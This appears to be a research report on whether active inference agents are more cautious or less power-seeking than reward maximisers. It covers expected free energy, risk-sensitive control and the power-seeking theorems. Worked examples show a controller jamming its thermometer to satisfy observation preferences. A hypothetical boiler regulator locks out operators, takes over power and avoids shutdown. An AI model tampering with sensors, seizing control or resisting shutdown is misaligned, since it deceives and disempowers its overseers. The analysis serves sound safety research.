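It also depends on how predictable the world is. If the agent has three buttons, each of which reliably produces a different one of the three outcomes, the entropy of every plan is zero and the scores are the rewards with their signs reversed. An agent that takes its best-scoring action then presses the first button every time. It matches its preferences, pressing the buttons 90%, 9% and 1% of the time, only if it samples its actions from a softmax with a precision of one. At a precision of ten, it presses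 the first button almost every time. Better knowledge and finer control make the results of a plan more certain, so a more capable active inference agent may behave more like a maximiser, unless it has plans that add randomness on purpose, as the greenhouse's low setting does.

The information term is also less distinctive than it looks, because reward maximisers value information when they can use it. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, examines a claim that an agent maximising expected utility would ignore a helpful cue. A T-shaped maze has a reward of 1 in one arm and a penalty of 1 in the other, and the agent can't leave an arm once it has entered. It has time to check a cue that shows which arm has the reward before it chooses. Guessing has an expected value of zero and checking has a value of 1, so an agent that plans two steps ahead checks. Unlike a reward maximiser,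 an active inference agent gives up some reward to learn about the state even when what it learns won't help it later.

### Two near relatives of active inference

Kuhn tests the claim that active inference subsumes expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice in economics. Kuhn models bounded rationality by limiting how far, in nats, a utility maximiser can move its beliefs from where they started. The solution is a preference distribution in which each outcome's probability is proportional to its prior probability times the exponential of its utility. The agent minimises the same divergence as an active inference agent when it sees the state, but otherwise its score is G without the ambiguity term, so the two objectives differ.

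Kuhn concludes that active inference covers simple reward maximisation but not all of expected utility theory. Economists let each extra unit of reward add less utility, so that the second million is worth less than the first, and Kuhn's counterexamples are gambles in which this matters. The preference distributions agree only if utility is a linear function of reward, or if active inference lets each agent have its own utilities. This mismatch is a serious issue for a theory of living things, but it matters less to an engineer, who can put the utilities into the formula in place of the rewards.

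The other related approach is control as inference, which uses probability theory to do reinforcement learning. The agent assumes that it will succeed and infers which actions it would have taken in that case. In the usual version, the probability of success at each step is the exponential of the reward. This leads to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where an agent gets credit both for reward and for keeping its actions varied.

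Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, trace the main difference between the two frameworks to where they encode goals. Control as inference adds a separate variable for success and leaves the model of the world unchanged, while active inference changes the model so that preferred observations become more probable in it. If a designer instead puts the preferences in the likelihood, the active inference objective becomes the control-as-inference objective for fully observed problems. According to Millidge and colleagues, standard active inference keeps an incentive to gather information, while control as inference explores only at random.

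*Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) derives an equivalent formulation of active inference from optimal control. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) treats active inference as one form of control as inference and notes that it needs no explicit reward function. However, the designer has to supply explicit preferences instead.

Entropy over actions differs from entropy over outcomes. If the earlier example had 99 more buttons, all leading to the worst outcome, a maximum-entropy learner at a temperature of 1 would produce that outcome about half the time, because so many actions lead to it. An active inference agent that samples its plans from a softmax would do the same, even though its preferences give that outcome a probability of only 0.01. To match those preferences, it would have to score its probability distribution over plans as a whole,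 but the standard scheme scores each fixed plan separately.

If an agent assumes it will succeed and can revise its beliefs about how the world responds, it may conclude that it will be lucky. Millidge and colleagues note that this typically makes the agent seek risks. Designers of control-as-inference methods usually prevent this by holding the agent's model of the world's responses fixed.

### Wanting and expecting

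In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes (2023) argues that talk of predictions obscures how agents pursue goals. A thermostat can be described as a feedback system, or as something that "predicts" a steady temperature and makes the prediction come true. Byrnes bets that people who think in terms of predictions will struggle to work out what happens when the spring sticks or when two thermostats share a heater, while people who think in terms of feedback will find both easy. Byrnes makes the same point about a lizard whose brain rewards it for warmth when it is cold and for coolness when it is hot.

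*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) argues that nobody knows beforehand which algorithm a lizard's brain runs, so finding the description that predicts it best is ordinary science. The reply favours active inference because it is more general and includes reinforcement learning as a limiting case. This is reasonable for lizards, but engineers know which algorithm an artificial agent runs. The reply also concedes that the free energy principle doesn't explain where preferences come from, and suggests treating them as an extra assumption.

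Byrnes also argues that changing predictions to fit the world and changing the world to fit predictions need different algorithms. An agent can correct a failed forecast using what actually happened, but a failed action doesn't show it what another action would have achieved. The reply accepts that most systems implement the two separately, but maintains that studying them as a whole is still useful. Practical active inference agents partly support Byrnes's argument, since they use variational free energy to perceive and expected free energy to plan.

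In December 2024 Byrnes added the objection most relevant to preferences, which is that people can want something without expecting it, or vice versa. A commenter in the online discussion *I don't get it, what does FEP/Active Inference give you for understanding* suggests an answer by describing a goal as just a distribution over future observations that the planning algorithm takes as an input. The greenhouse controller can then have a preference for one outcome and a forecast of another, as long as it stores the two separately. But a preference that is separate from every forecast functions as a reward, so this answer concedes most of the claim that preferences can be translated into rewards.

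The objection is stronger when a single model supplies both preferences and predictions. Kiefer points out that a separate preference distribution is common in simulations but not fundamental to active inference, and that some formulations derive preferences from the model that makes predictions. A designer who wants the agent to foresee disasters has reason to keep any optimism bias out of its forecasts.

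### Which formula is the expected free energy?

Proponents often justify expected free energy by extending perception into the future. They argue that an agent that minimises free energy now must expect to minimise it later, and that because later observations are uncertain, it has to minimise an expected value. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley show that this argument leads to a different formula from expected free energy (*Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, 2020).

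Millidge and colleagues require a free energy for the future to keep two properties of the present one. Minimising it should bring the agent's approximate beliefs closer to the exact ones, and it should never be lower than the expected surprise, measured against the preferred distribution. The formula that meets both conditions, which they call the free energy of the future, is the expected free energy, G, plus the epistemic value. Adding the epistemic value cancels G's bonus for learning, and if the designer writes the preferences into the likelihood, the formula even penalises learning. G itself is usually lower than the expected surprise, and the gap grows with the amount of information the agent expects to gain. They conclude that the drive to explore doesn't follow from minimising free energy but is built into the definition of G. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine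 Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) makes the same argument.

Their own proposal, the free energy of the expected future, measures how far the agent's predicted future is from the one it wants, over states and observations jointly. The prediction comes from an unbiased model and the target from a biased copy, which also deals with Byrnes's worry about wanting and expecting. The quantity equals G minus ambiguity, so it is also the score of Kuhn's bounded utility maximiser. An agent that uses it still seeks information but no longer avoids noisy observations. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020) uses it as the agent's objective, so the choice of objective affects agents that people build.

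Friston and colleagues defend expected free energy as "a fairly universal objective function" because its terms appear in many other accounts of good decisions, including experimental design and control as inference. They also derive it from physics, but Champion and colleagues explain that the derivation applies to systems with almost no random noise, where ambiguity is practically zero. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that the ambiguity term is redundant in such systems, but keep it in applications so that agents seek out unambiguous situations.

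Champion and colleagues compare two possible definitions. The first, risk over states plus ambiguity, has a published justification but yields only two of the four formulas in common use. The second, risk over observations plus ambiguity, yields all four, the first two as upper bounds, but has so far been justified only by intuition. They also show that a designer who needs preferences over both states and observations can't choose the preferences over observations freely. If a sensor is right only 60% of the time, a target of 80% "warm" readings would require the two states to have probabilities of 2 and −1, which is impossible. The greenhouse thermometer is right 90% of the time, so it would read "warm" 80% of the time if the greenhouse were warm 87.5% of the time, but no distribution over states would make it read "warm" 99% of the time.

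The choice of formula can decide whether an agent does its job. Give the greenhouse controller one more plan, in which it leaves the heater off and jams the thermometer so that it always reads "warm". The greenhouse then has a 10% chance of being warm, as it does now. Lower scores are better:

| Formula | Low | High | Jam the thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy of the future | 0.500 | 0.362 | 0.223 |
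| G with preferences over observations | 0.325 | 0.362 | 0.223 |
| Free energy of the expected future | 0.000 | 0.037 | 0.223 |
| G with preferences over states | 0.325 | 0.459 | 1.560 |

With the usual G and preferences over observations, the controller jams the thermometer. A thermometer that always reads "warm" does so more often than the target specifies, but it has no ambiguity, which outweighs the mismatch. A controller that minimises the free energy of the expected future doesn't jam the thermometer, but only because the jammed thermometer would read "warm" too often. If it could rig the thermometer to read "warm" at random 80% of the time, that plan would score the same as actually heating the greenhouse.

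Preferences over states give the clearest protection against jamming the thermometer, because the controller's model still forecasts a cold greenhouse whatever the thermometer reads. A reward maximiser gets the same protection if its designer rewards the warmth its model estimates instead of the thermometer's reading. But Champion and colleagues warn that preferences over states can be hard to specify when a deep neural network learns the states, because people may be unable to tell what each state represents. Preferences over observations are often more practical, so designers of large agents may use them even though they reward jamming the thermometer.

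## Formal tests of the claim that the agent is cautious

Proponents have a mathematical reason for expecting caution. Risk is a KL divergence, and its value generally depends on the order of the two distributions. Expected free energy uses the order KL( predicted ‖ preferred ), which statisticians call the reverse KL. In *Possible Principles*, Da Costa and colleagues call it mode-seeking (a mode is a peak of a distribution) and expect it to keep the agent away from outcomes that are improbable under its preferences. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa and colleagues infer risk aversion from mode-seeking in a single sentence, which does not give that step enough support.

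### What mode-seeking amounts to

Their source for mode-seeking is Minka's *Divergence measures and message passing* (2005), which is about replacing a complicated distribution with a simpler one. Minka takes two binary variables that always agree. Both are 0 with probability 1/4 and both are 1 with probability 3/4. The simpler distribution has to treat them as independent, so it can't copy this pattern. Minimising the reverse KL puts all the probability on both being 1, because keeping the smaller peak would mean giving some probability to pairs that disagree. Minimising the KL in the opposite order, KL( target ‖ approximation ), keeps both peaks but gives a probability of 3/8 to pairs that never occur.

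The first solution would look cautious if the impossible pairs were catastrophes, but only a preferred probability of exactly zero rules an outcome out completely, as with fire in the greenhouse. The peak that vanished in Minka's example was smaller but not dangerous. An agent that seeks the largest peak of its preference distribution pursues the outcome it most prefers, which sometimes requires a gamble.

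Mode-seeking also depends on which shapes the approximation can take. If it could take any shape, minimising the divergence in either order would reproduce the target exactly, including its unlikely outcomes. An agent can choose only among the plans it has, so the outcomes it gives up depend on those plans as well as on the divergence.

The reverse KL is not unique to active inference. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) points out that the main reinforcement learning methods for training language models to reason also minimise it. The paper treats the result as a defect, because the models settle on one kind of solution and stop producing others. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, studied models that train for reward while a penalty keeps them close to a reference model. They found that "mode-seeking" is too simple a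 description, because the reward, the reference model and the type and strength of the penalty together determine the target distribution. Likewise, one has to know an active inference agent's target distribution before asking how the agent approaches it.

### The T-maze

Da Costa and colleagues illustrate their claim with a T-shaped maze. Its four locations are the middle (where the agent starts), two top arms, and the bottom. One top arm pays $1,000 for every step the agent spends there and the other costs it $1,000 a step, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The bottom pays nothing and has a coloured cue that shows which arm pays. The agent gets two moves and, unlike in the maze described earlier, can leave an arm after entering it.

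An agent that checks the cue first therefore makes $1,000 for certain. An agent that tries an arm first finds out which arm pays by being there, and ends up with $2,000 if it guessed right or nothing if it guessed wrong. Da Costa and colleagues report these results for three agents:

| Agent | First move | Final total |
|---|---|---|
| Active inference | The cue | $1,000 for certain |
| Reward plus information gain | The cue or either arm, at random | $2,000, $1,000 or $0, each one time in three |
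| Reward only | Any of the four locations, at random | The same as the row above if it leaves the middle; otherwise $1,000 or −$1,000 (one in four each) or $0 (one in two) |

The first two agents average $1,000 and the third averages $750. The third does worse because it considers only the immediate reward, which averages zero everywhere, so a quarter of the time it wastes its first move by staying put. A reward maximiser that planned both moves together would never waste a move this way, but it would still have no preference between the cue and an arm, since both routes average $1,000. By contrast, the active inference agent takes the certain $1,000, as most people do.

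Da Costa and colleagues explain this in words but don't calculate the scores. They say the top arms risk a punishment, the middle is ambiguous because it doesn't show which arm holds the reward, and the bottom avoids both problems. The calculations below are not in their paper but use its formula and rewards.

The log-preferences are the rewards (1,000 nats for the paying arm, −1,000 for the losing arm and 0 elsewhere) plus a constant, apart from what looks like a slip in the sign. Trying an arm gives an even chance of 1,000 and −1,000, which averages zero. Going to the cue or staying in the middle also averages zero. The agent's uncertainty about which arm pays adds the same entropy to every option, so the risk is the same for all four first moves, at about 1,000 nats. Ambiguity is also the same for all four, because it is zero everywhere in the maze. For example, an agent in the middle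 always sees the middle, whichever arm pays.

All four first moves therefore tie. If the agent looks two moves ahead, staying in the middle becomes worse, but the cue and the arms still tie because both routes have the same average log-preference and reveal the same information. If the preferences are attached to observations instead of states, the middle loses by 0.69 nats on the first move because the agent learns nothing there, but the cue still ties with the arms. The agent in the table's second row behaves this way. The cautious choice that Da Costa and colleagues report doesn't follow from their formula and these preferences.

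The agent's preferred probability for the punishment is about 10⁸⁶⁹ times smaller than for the reward, but its preferred probability for a step on which nothing happens is also about 10⁴³⁴ times smaller. The punishment doesn't deter the agent because it treats an uneventful step as 1,000 nats worse than the reward, so it gains nothing by playing safe.

### One dollar's difference

Da Costa and colleagues concede that a reward maximiser can be made to act like their agent with two small changes. The designer charges it $1 for being in the middle, where it learns nothing, and scores the loss as −1,001 instead of −1,000, on the grounds that losing money hurts more than winning the same amount pleases. The average payoff from the arms is now slightly below zero, so the agent goes to the cue.

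They object that such numbers are arbitrary. The designer has no reason to choose −1,001 over −1,005, and although the choice makes no difference in this maze, it could change behaviour unexpectedly in a complicated environment. Tuning rewards by hand is also notoriously difficult. They would rather leave the true reward unchanged and build the caution into the agent's objective.

The complaint about tuning is fair, but by the calculations above, the active inference agent needs the −1,001 too. Someone also has to choose its exchange rate between dollars and nats.

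Kuhn replies that diminishing utility is a more principled way to get caution. If utility is the square root of the total in thousands of dollars, checking the cue is worth 1 and trying an arm is worth 0.71, so the agent chooses the cue. This applies one rule to every reward and doesn't single out the loss.

Kuhn also gives a case in which the utility maximiser is more cautious than the active inference agent. A paraglider can try to climb a 1 km mountain, with a 60% chance of success, or a 1.5 km mountain, with a 40% chance. Failure means falling into a chasm, which has a reward of zero. Both climbs have an expected reward of 0.6 and the same entropy, so the active inference agent is indifferent between them. A utility maximiser with diminishing returns chooses the lower mountain.

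In the simplest gamble, the active inference agent even favours risk. The agent chooses between nothing for certain and an even chance of winning or losing $1,000, with preferences set from the rewards as before and outcomes it can see directly. The average log-preference is the same for both options, but the gamble has an entropy of 0.69 nats and the certain outcome has none. Entropy lowers the score, and the agent prefers lower scores, so it takes the gamble. If the designer changes the reward for losing to −1,001, a reward maximiser declines. The active inference agent still gambles, because the change lowers the average log-preference by only half a nat, which is less than the gamble's entropy. It stops only when the reward for losing is below about −1,001.39.

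### Preferences stated as probabilities

A designer could also write down the preferred probabilities directly, without starting from rewards. Suppose there are three outcomes, good, neutral and bad, and the agent can either accept the neutral one for certain or take an even gamble between the good and the bad. The table below gives the risks in nats, where lower is better. The last column shows what a reward maximiser would do with the log-preferences as its rewards.

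| Preferred probabilities (good, neutral, bad) | Gamble | Neutral | Active inference agent | Reward maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.099, 0.001 | 2.81 | 2.31 | Declines | Declines |
| 0.9, 0.095, 0.005 | 2.01 | 2.35 | Gambles | Declines |
| 0.9, 0.09, 0.01 | 1.66 | 2.41 | Gambles | Gambles |
| 0.99, 0.009, 0.001 | 2.77 | 4.71 | Gambles | Gambles |

In the first row the agent is cautious, as proponents say it should be. In the third it accepts a 50% chance of an outcome that it is supposed to bring about only 1% of the time. Writing g, n and b for the three preferred probabilities, the active inference agent declines the gamble only when

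n > 2√(gb)

The reward maximiser declines whenever n is greater than √(gb). The active inference agent's threshold is twice as high because of the entropy of the gamble. So with the same preferences, the reward maximiser turns down every gamble of this kind that the active inference agent turns down, and some that the active inference agent accepts.

The last row matters most for safety. The designer gives the bad outcome the same low probability as in the first row, but raises the good outcome's from 0.9 to 0.99 by taking probability from the neutral one. The agent now prefers the gamble by a wide margin. In these examples, the agent's caution depends both on how much worse than the safe alternative it rates the bad outcome and on how much better it rates the good one, so raising the good outcome's probability can undo the effect of making the bad outcome improbable.

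### Asking for caution openly

In their 2020 synthesis, Da Costa and colleagues connect the risk term to KL control, a method from engineering that steers a system towards a reference distribution, and say that in economics it leads to risk-sensitive policies. But in *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (2026), Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki, engineers who work on KL control, call the standard version "inherently risk-neutral" because it doesn't explicitly account for extreme events.

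Risk-sensitive control does so with a separate parameter, θ. Instead of minimising the average cost, the controller minimises

(1/θ) ln E( exp(θ × cost) ) ≈ average cost + (θ/2) × variance of cost

The approximation holds when θ is small. A positive θ makes the controller avoid variable results, a negative θ makes it seek them, and as θ approaches zero the controller returns to minimising the average. In the maze, with money measured in thousands and θ set to 1, trying an arm is worth 0.57 and checking the cue is worth 1. A reward maximiser with this objective therefore checks the cue, with the reward for the losing arm unchanged.

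A designer can do something similar with divergences. The Rényi divergence generalises the KL divergence by adding a parameter called the order, α:

D( Q ‖ P ) = 1/(α − 1) × ln E( (Q/P)^(α − 1) )

The average is over Q, the predictions. As α approaches 1, the divergence becomes the ordinary KL divergence, and higher orders give more weight to outcomes that Q makes much more likely than P does. Kataoka and colleagues prove that minimising the divergence of order α is equivalent to risk-sensitive control with θ proportional to α − 1. Their proof assumes that noise and control act on the system through the same channels, and that the cost of control is scaled to the noise. Orders above 1 produce risk aversion, orders below 1 produce risk-seeking, and the KL divergence, at order 1, is risk-neutral.

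In the third row of the table, the gamble scores 3.23 nats at order 2, while the neutral outcome still scores 2.41. The agent therefore declines a gamble that it would have taken under the KL divergence, even though its preferences are the same. The drawback is that expected free energy no longer splits neatly into extrinsic and epistemic value, because that step relies on the ordinary logarithmic average.

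Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, had already proved a version for systems that move in discrete steps. They used it to derive risk-sensitive forms of two standard reinforcement learning algorithms with only minor changes. Reward maximisers can therefore have an explicit setting for caution, which the standard expected free energy lacks.

Another approach is to limit how often something bad may happen. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximises reward subject to a cap on a separately measured cost. *Chance-Constrained Active Inference* (van de Laar, Şenöz and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar idea to active inference. In its simulation, a drone has to stay above a height of 1 in a gusty vertical wind. One version of the agent has a hard limit of 1% on the forecast probability of being below that height. The other has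 an ordinary preference distribution, a bell curve centred on a height of 2 with 1% of its area below 1.

Over 10,000 runs, the drone with the rule mostly stayed within the 1% limit, while the drone with the preference systematically exceeded it. The preferred distribution was slightly narrower than the spread that the wind produced, so even a drone that aimed perfectly at a height of 2 would have dropped too low about 1.3% of the time. Giving an outcome a preferred probability of 1% therefore doesn't limit its actual probability to 1%. Unlike the drone with the rule, the drone with the preference also kept pushing itself back down whenever it rose above 2, although being higher was safe.

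The rule has drawbacks. When van de Laar and colleagues also penalised large control movements, the drone responded more gently but spent longer in the unsafe zone. Their agents minimised a simpler free energy that gave them no drive to seek information, and both knew the average wind and its variability exactly. A limit on forecast probabilities protects an agent much less when its forecasts are wrong.

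## Arguments about control of the environment under a limited target

VERSES argues that homeostatic objectives are self-limiting because an agent with a finite target can reach it and stop, whereas a reward maximiser can always seek more reward. Critics accept that the target is finite but doubt that the agent would stop after reaching it, because it also has to stay there.

### Staying on target

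A preference distribution applies at every step the agent plans for. A greenhouse that is warm now may not be warm tomorrow, because a storm could break the glass or the gardener could unplug the heater. More control over the environment makes such disturbances rarer, so an agent that looks ahead has a reason to gain control even when it already has everything it prefers.

Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems made up of people and AIs, describes this persistence in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview with Filan. In the original theory, an animal has a "fixed prior" about its body temperature, which it can't revise. When its temperature drops, it can't get used to being cold, so it has to change something in the world. Kulveit adds that a system with no such preferences would, by default, try to make its environment more predictable. That would also give it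 some reason to seek control.

Nick Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence applies to small goals as well as large ones. His 2012 formulation, quoted in Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), covers anything that makes an agent more likely to achieve its goal, across many different goals and circumstances. An agent whose only goal is to keep one greenhouse warm can still improve its chances of success, unless success is already certain.

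Some researchers have hoped to avoid this with satisficers, agents that settle for a good enough result. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes two ways to build one. A designer can cap the utility itself, for instance by giving no credit for paperclips after the tenth. Such an agent is still a maximiser, and once it has made ten paperclips it may "obsessively count" them to be more certain that there are ten. The designer can instead set a threshold for *expected* utility. With one unit of utility per paperclip and a threshold of nine, the agent is content once it is 90% sure of having made ten.

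The second design is better, but if the agent can modify itself, turning itself into a maximiser is an easy way to reach the threshold. Armstrong's title, "Satisficers want to become maximisers", may put this too strongly, since a satisficer has no reason to prefer this to any other adequate plan. But it has no reason to avoid it either, so its behaviour depends on how it chooses among the plans that meet the threshold.

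The standard active inference agent has no threshold at which a plan counts as good enough, although Friston and colleagues describe active inference as satisficing. It compares plans by their expected free energy, however small the differences. It resembles Armstrong's agent with capped utility, in that its risk can't fall below zero but it still favours a plan with a risk of 0.001 nats over one with a risk of 0.002.

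Leventov goes furthest, equating instrumental convergence with minimising expected free energy. On this view, an active inference agent protects itself from surprises by predicting them or by moving to surroundings that are predictable and suit its preferences. The framework doesn't specify how far ahead the agent should plan. Leventov suggests that it should plan for its whole lifetime, which for an AI might have no end, so the agent would keep improving its ability to plan further ahead and carry out its plans. Leventov tentatively proposes a safeguard in which an AI perceives the world only through people, although that would also give it a reason to control those people.

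This argument identifies a real tendency but isn't a proof, because minimising expected free energy leads to control only when control lowers expected free energy. Whether it does depends on the agent's preferences and the plans available. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) also matches the standard instrumental goals to active inference, but its formula includes an explicit drive for control, so the match is unsurprising.

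### A regulator that might seize control

In an example made up for this report, a regulator has to keep the pressure in a boiler within a safe range. It directly observes whether the pressure is in range, so there is no ambiguity and expected free energy equals risk. The designer gives "in range" a preferred probability of 99.9%. Normal operation keeps the pressure in range 99% of the time. The regulator could raise this to 99.9% by seizing extra control, locking out the operators and taking over the building's power supply.

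Seizing control matches the preferences exactly, so its risk is zero. For ordinary running, the risk at each step is

0.99 ln( 0.99/0.999 ) + 0.01 ln( 0.01/0.001 ) = 0.014 nats

Over one step this hardly matters, because a softmax with a precision of one would choose to seize control only 50.4% of the time. But the regulator scores whole sequences of actions, so the differences add up. Over 1,000 steps they total 14 nats, which makes the odds about 1.3 million to one in favour of seizing control. The regulator is therefore nearly certain to take over, even though its target is finite and it can almost meet that target without interfering with anyone.

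Now suppose the designer writes 99% instead of 99.9%. The table gives the scores over 1,000 steps, in nats, where lower is better. It also shows how a reward maximiser would score the plans if its reward were the log-preference.

| Preferred share in range | Score | Ordinary running | Seizing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | Risk | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| 99.9% | Extrinsic value alone, sign reversed | 70.1 | 7.9 |
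| 99% | Risk | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| 99% | Extrinsic value alone, sign reversed | 56.0 | 14.6 |

With the softer target, ordinary running matches the target exactly and seizing control overshoots it, so the odds are now about 840 to one against seizing control. The reward maximiser still seizes control, because more time in range is always better for it.

This is the strongest version of the proponents' case because it compares two agents that have the same preferences, model and options but differ on exactly the point that critics raise. It doesn't rely on analogies with living things or vague talk of balance. Matching a distribution, instead of maximising, can remove the motive to seize control.

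### What the regulator's restraint depends on

The designer first has to accept a soft target. Few engineers would specify that a boiler should be at an unsafe pressure one step in a hundred, and even fewer would accept a similar failure rate for a surgical robot. The more important the task, the closer to 100% they will want the target to be, and at 99.9% the regulator takes over.

Ordinary running also has to keep the pressure in range at least about 97.6% of the time. Below that, seizing control would come closer to the 99% target, even though it overshoots. Even a shortfall of less than two percentage points could therefore lead the regulator to take over.

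A badly calibrated agent can have a reason to take over even when the world already satisfies its preferences. Suppose ordinary running keeps the pressure in range 99% of the time, but the regulator's model predicts 97%. The odds are then about 600 to one in favour of seizing control.

Permanent disruptions are harder to deal with, because the chance that one has already happened grows over time. Suppose that at each step there is a one in 10,000 chance that someone will switch the regulator off for good, that the pressure then leaves the safe range, and that seizing control would prevent this. Under normal operation, the forecast chance of being in range starts near 100% but falls to about 90% by the thousandth step. The risk over the whole period comes to about 62 nats, compared with 6.7 for seizing control. With a 99% target, the regulator doesn't seize control if it plans 100 steps ahead,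 but does if it plans more than about 250. It avoids shutdown because it has to be running to keep the pressure in range, even though it places no value on its own survival.

Even when all these conditions hold, the preferences limit how steady the pressure is, but not how much control the regulator has. It could lock out the operators and then deliberately let the pressure stray one step in a hundred. That plan has zero risk, the same as ordinary running, so any small advantage of the takeover would lead the regulator to choose it. The restraint in the 99% case therefore depends on the agent having no way to take control and use it sparingly.

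If an agent's preferences are about observations, the easiest way to satisfy them may be to alter its own sensors, as with the jammed thermometer. Kulveit suggests to Filan that people might fall into similar traps more often if convincing illusions were easy to create.

### Other ways to weaken the motive

A designer who needs the 99.9% target has other options, the simplest of which is to shorten the planning horizon. Over ten steps, the regulator gains only 0.14 nats by seizing control, so a softmax with a precision of one gives nearly equal probability to seizing control and not seizing it. If taking over requires several steps of preparation, a planner whose horizon ends before the preparation does will calculate no benefit from it.

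However, an agent that always takes the best-scoring plan will act on any gain it can foresee, however small. A short horizon also makes the agent less useful, because many valuable jobs require long plans. And if the agent learns a value function, which summarises what it can expect beyond the steps it plans explicitly, that function may include the long-term benefit of control even if its planning horizon is short.

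Penalties on action are more reliable, provided the designer applies them in the right way. Suppose that seizing control carries a one-off penalty of five nats. The benefit of control exceeds this penalty after about 356 steps, so a regulator with a longer horizon still takes over. A continuing penalty of more than 0.014 nats for every step of extra control would prevent this at any horizon. But if the penalty applies to all strong actions, the regulator may respond too weakly to a real emergency. Similarly, van de Laar and colleagues' drone spent longer in the unsafe zone when they penalised large control movements.

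Some active inference models also include habits, which are prior probabilities for policies. The agent multiplies them by the softmax weights, so a strong habit of ordinary running makes a takeover less likely. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, the habit would have to favour ordinary running by 1.3 million to one to cancel the advantage of seizing control. With 2,000 steps, it would have to do so by about 1.7 trillion to one, because doubling the horizon squares the odds. If the agent learns its habits by counting how often it has used each policy, they will strengthen far too slowly to offset this advantage as the horizon lengthens.

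The best reply is to include people in the preferences. If the regulator's preferences also assign a 99.9% probability to seeing, at each step, that the operators can reach the controls, then locking them out for certain would add 6.9 nats of risk per step. That is about 500 times as much as the regulator gains, so locking them out would not be worthwhile over any horizon. In the Asimov sketch, the preference for low harm is meant to work similarly.

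This protects only what the designer thought to include. The regulator could leave the controls accessible and still take over the power supply, or make sure that the operators never want to use the controls. A preference about people also gives the agent a reason to influence them, since it can more easily keep an operator contented by managing what the operator hears. The designer of a reward maximiser can add the same protection by attaching a large penalty to locking people out.

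### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The regulator is a single case. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, looked for a general tendency among reward maximisers. They study Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each one. Roughly, a state has more power if it is a better starting point for achieving many different goals:

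Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E( V(s) − R(s) )

V(s) is the maximum total reward the agent could collect from state s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The discount factor γ, between zero and one, sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over possible reward functions. Turner and colleagues prove that if an environment has certain symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. Environments in which someone can switch the agent off often have these symmetries, because the agent can reach many states if it stays on but only one if it is switched off.

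Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give an illustration from Pac-Man. A ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, but he can reach either a cherry or an apple if he goes right. Of the six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple, four make survival the best outcome and two make death the best. Whenever death has the highest utility, swapping its utility with that of either fruit makes survival best.

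In the theorems, "most" means that if you shuffle which outcome gets which value in a set of goals, most of the shuffled versions favour keeping options open. The theorems don't establish which version a designer would choose.

Turner and Tadepalli then show that the result depends on the agent's decision rule being retargetable, meaning that shuffling its goals can redirect it from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. The agent doesn't have to maximise anything. The result covers satisficers, and even agents that try to get as little utility as possible. In the Pac-Man example, a satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random between the two outcomes worth 10 and 5. It survives for certain in two of the six assignments and half the time in the other four, so no assignment makes death more likely than survival.

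### Does the result cover active inference?

The theorem includes softmax choice, which Turner and Tadepalli call Boltzmann rationality. An agent that applied a softmax to extrinsic value alone would fit their definition exactly, with log-preferences as utilities. The main theorem doesn't apply directly to an agent that uses the full expected free energy, which isn't just an expected utility because it also depends on the entropy of the predicted outcomes.

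But Turner and Tadepalli also prove a more general lemma that covers many active inference agents. It requires that if someone relabels the outcomes in both the plans and the goals, the agent is at least as likely to choose each relabelled plan as it was to choose the original. The KL divergence meets this condition because it depends only on how the predicted and preferred probabilities pair up, not on the names of the outcomes. A softmax over risk therefore meets it too. Ambiguity can break the symmetry if some plans have noisier observations than the ones they swap with. The lemma applies to the full score when the agent sees outcomes directly or the swapped plans are equally ambiguous.

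The theorem also applies to agents that choose probabilistically. If the utilities in the Pac-Man example are replaced with preferred probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, a softmax with a precision of one picks each outcome with its preferred probability. Pac-Man then dies 90% of the time in two of the six ways to assign these probabilities to the outcomes, and survives at least 91% of the time in the other four.

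This is limited evidence of how strong the motive is. A rule that ignores goals and picks one of the three outcomes at random has no drive for power, yet it also satisfies the theorem, because it survives two times in three. The theorem concerns how many goals favour the larger set of outcomes, whereas the regulator's odds measure how much one agent gains from control.

Turner and Tadepalli also note that a "stubborn" rule, which always picks the same option, isn't retargetable. Their result therefore wouldn't apply to an active inference agent governed entirely by a fixed habit, though such an agent would also be useless for any new task. They don't see how to apply the result to partially observable worlds with infinitely many states, which would include many realistic settings for active inference. They are also less concerned about agents that a designer can retarget toward different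 actions but not toward different final outcomes.

Retargetability also helps make an agent useful. Turner and Tadepalli compare two learning algorithms on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with very sparse rewards. The weaker one, DQN, can't learn to leave the first room whatever reward it receives, so nobody can redirect it to a goal elsewhere. The stronger one, Go-Explore, can reach far more of the game and so pursue many more goals. Da Costa and colleagues recommend active inference partly because users can state an agent's goals explicitly, but the theorem relies on that same flexibility.

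### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that results like these fall well short of showing that AI threatens humanity. An agent may not pursue power even if power would help it achieve its goals, because agents usually care about more than one thing. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, for example, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no chance of being caught. An agent may also pursue some power, but not enough to disempower humanity permanently. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others, but their proofs concern options and shutdown.

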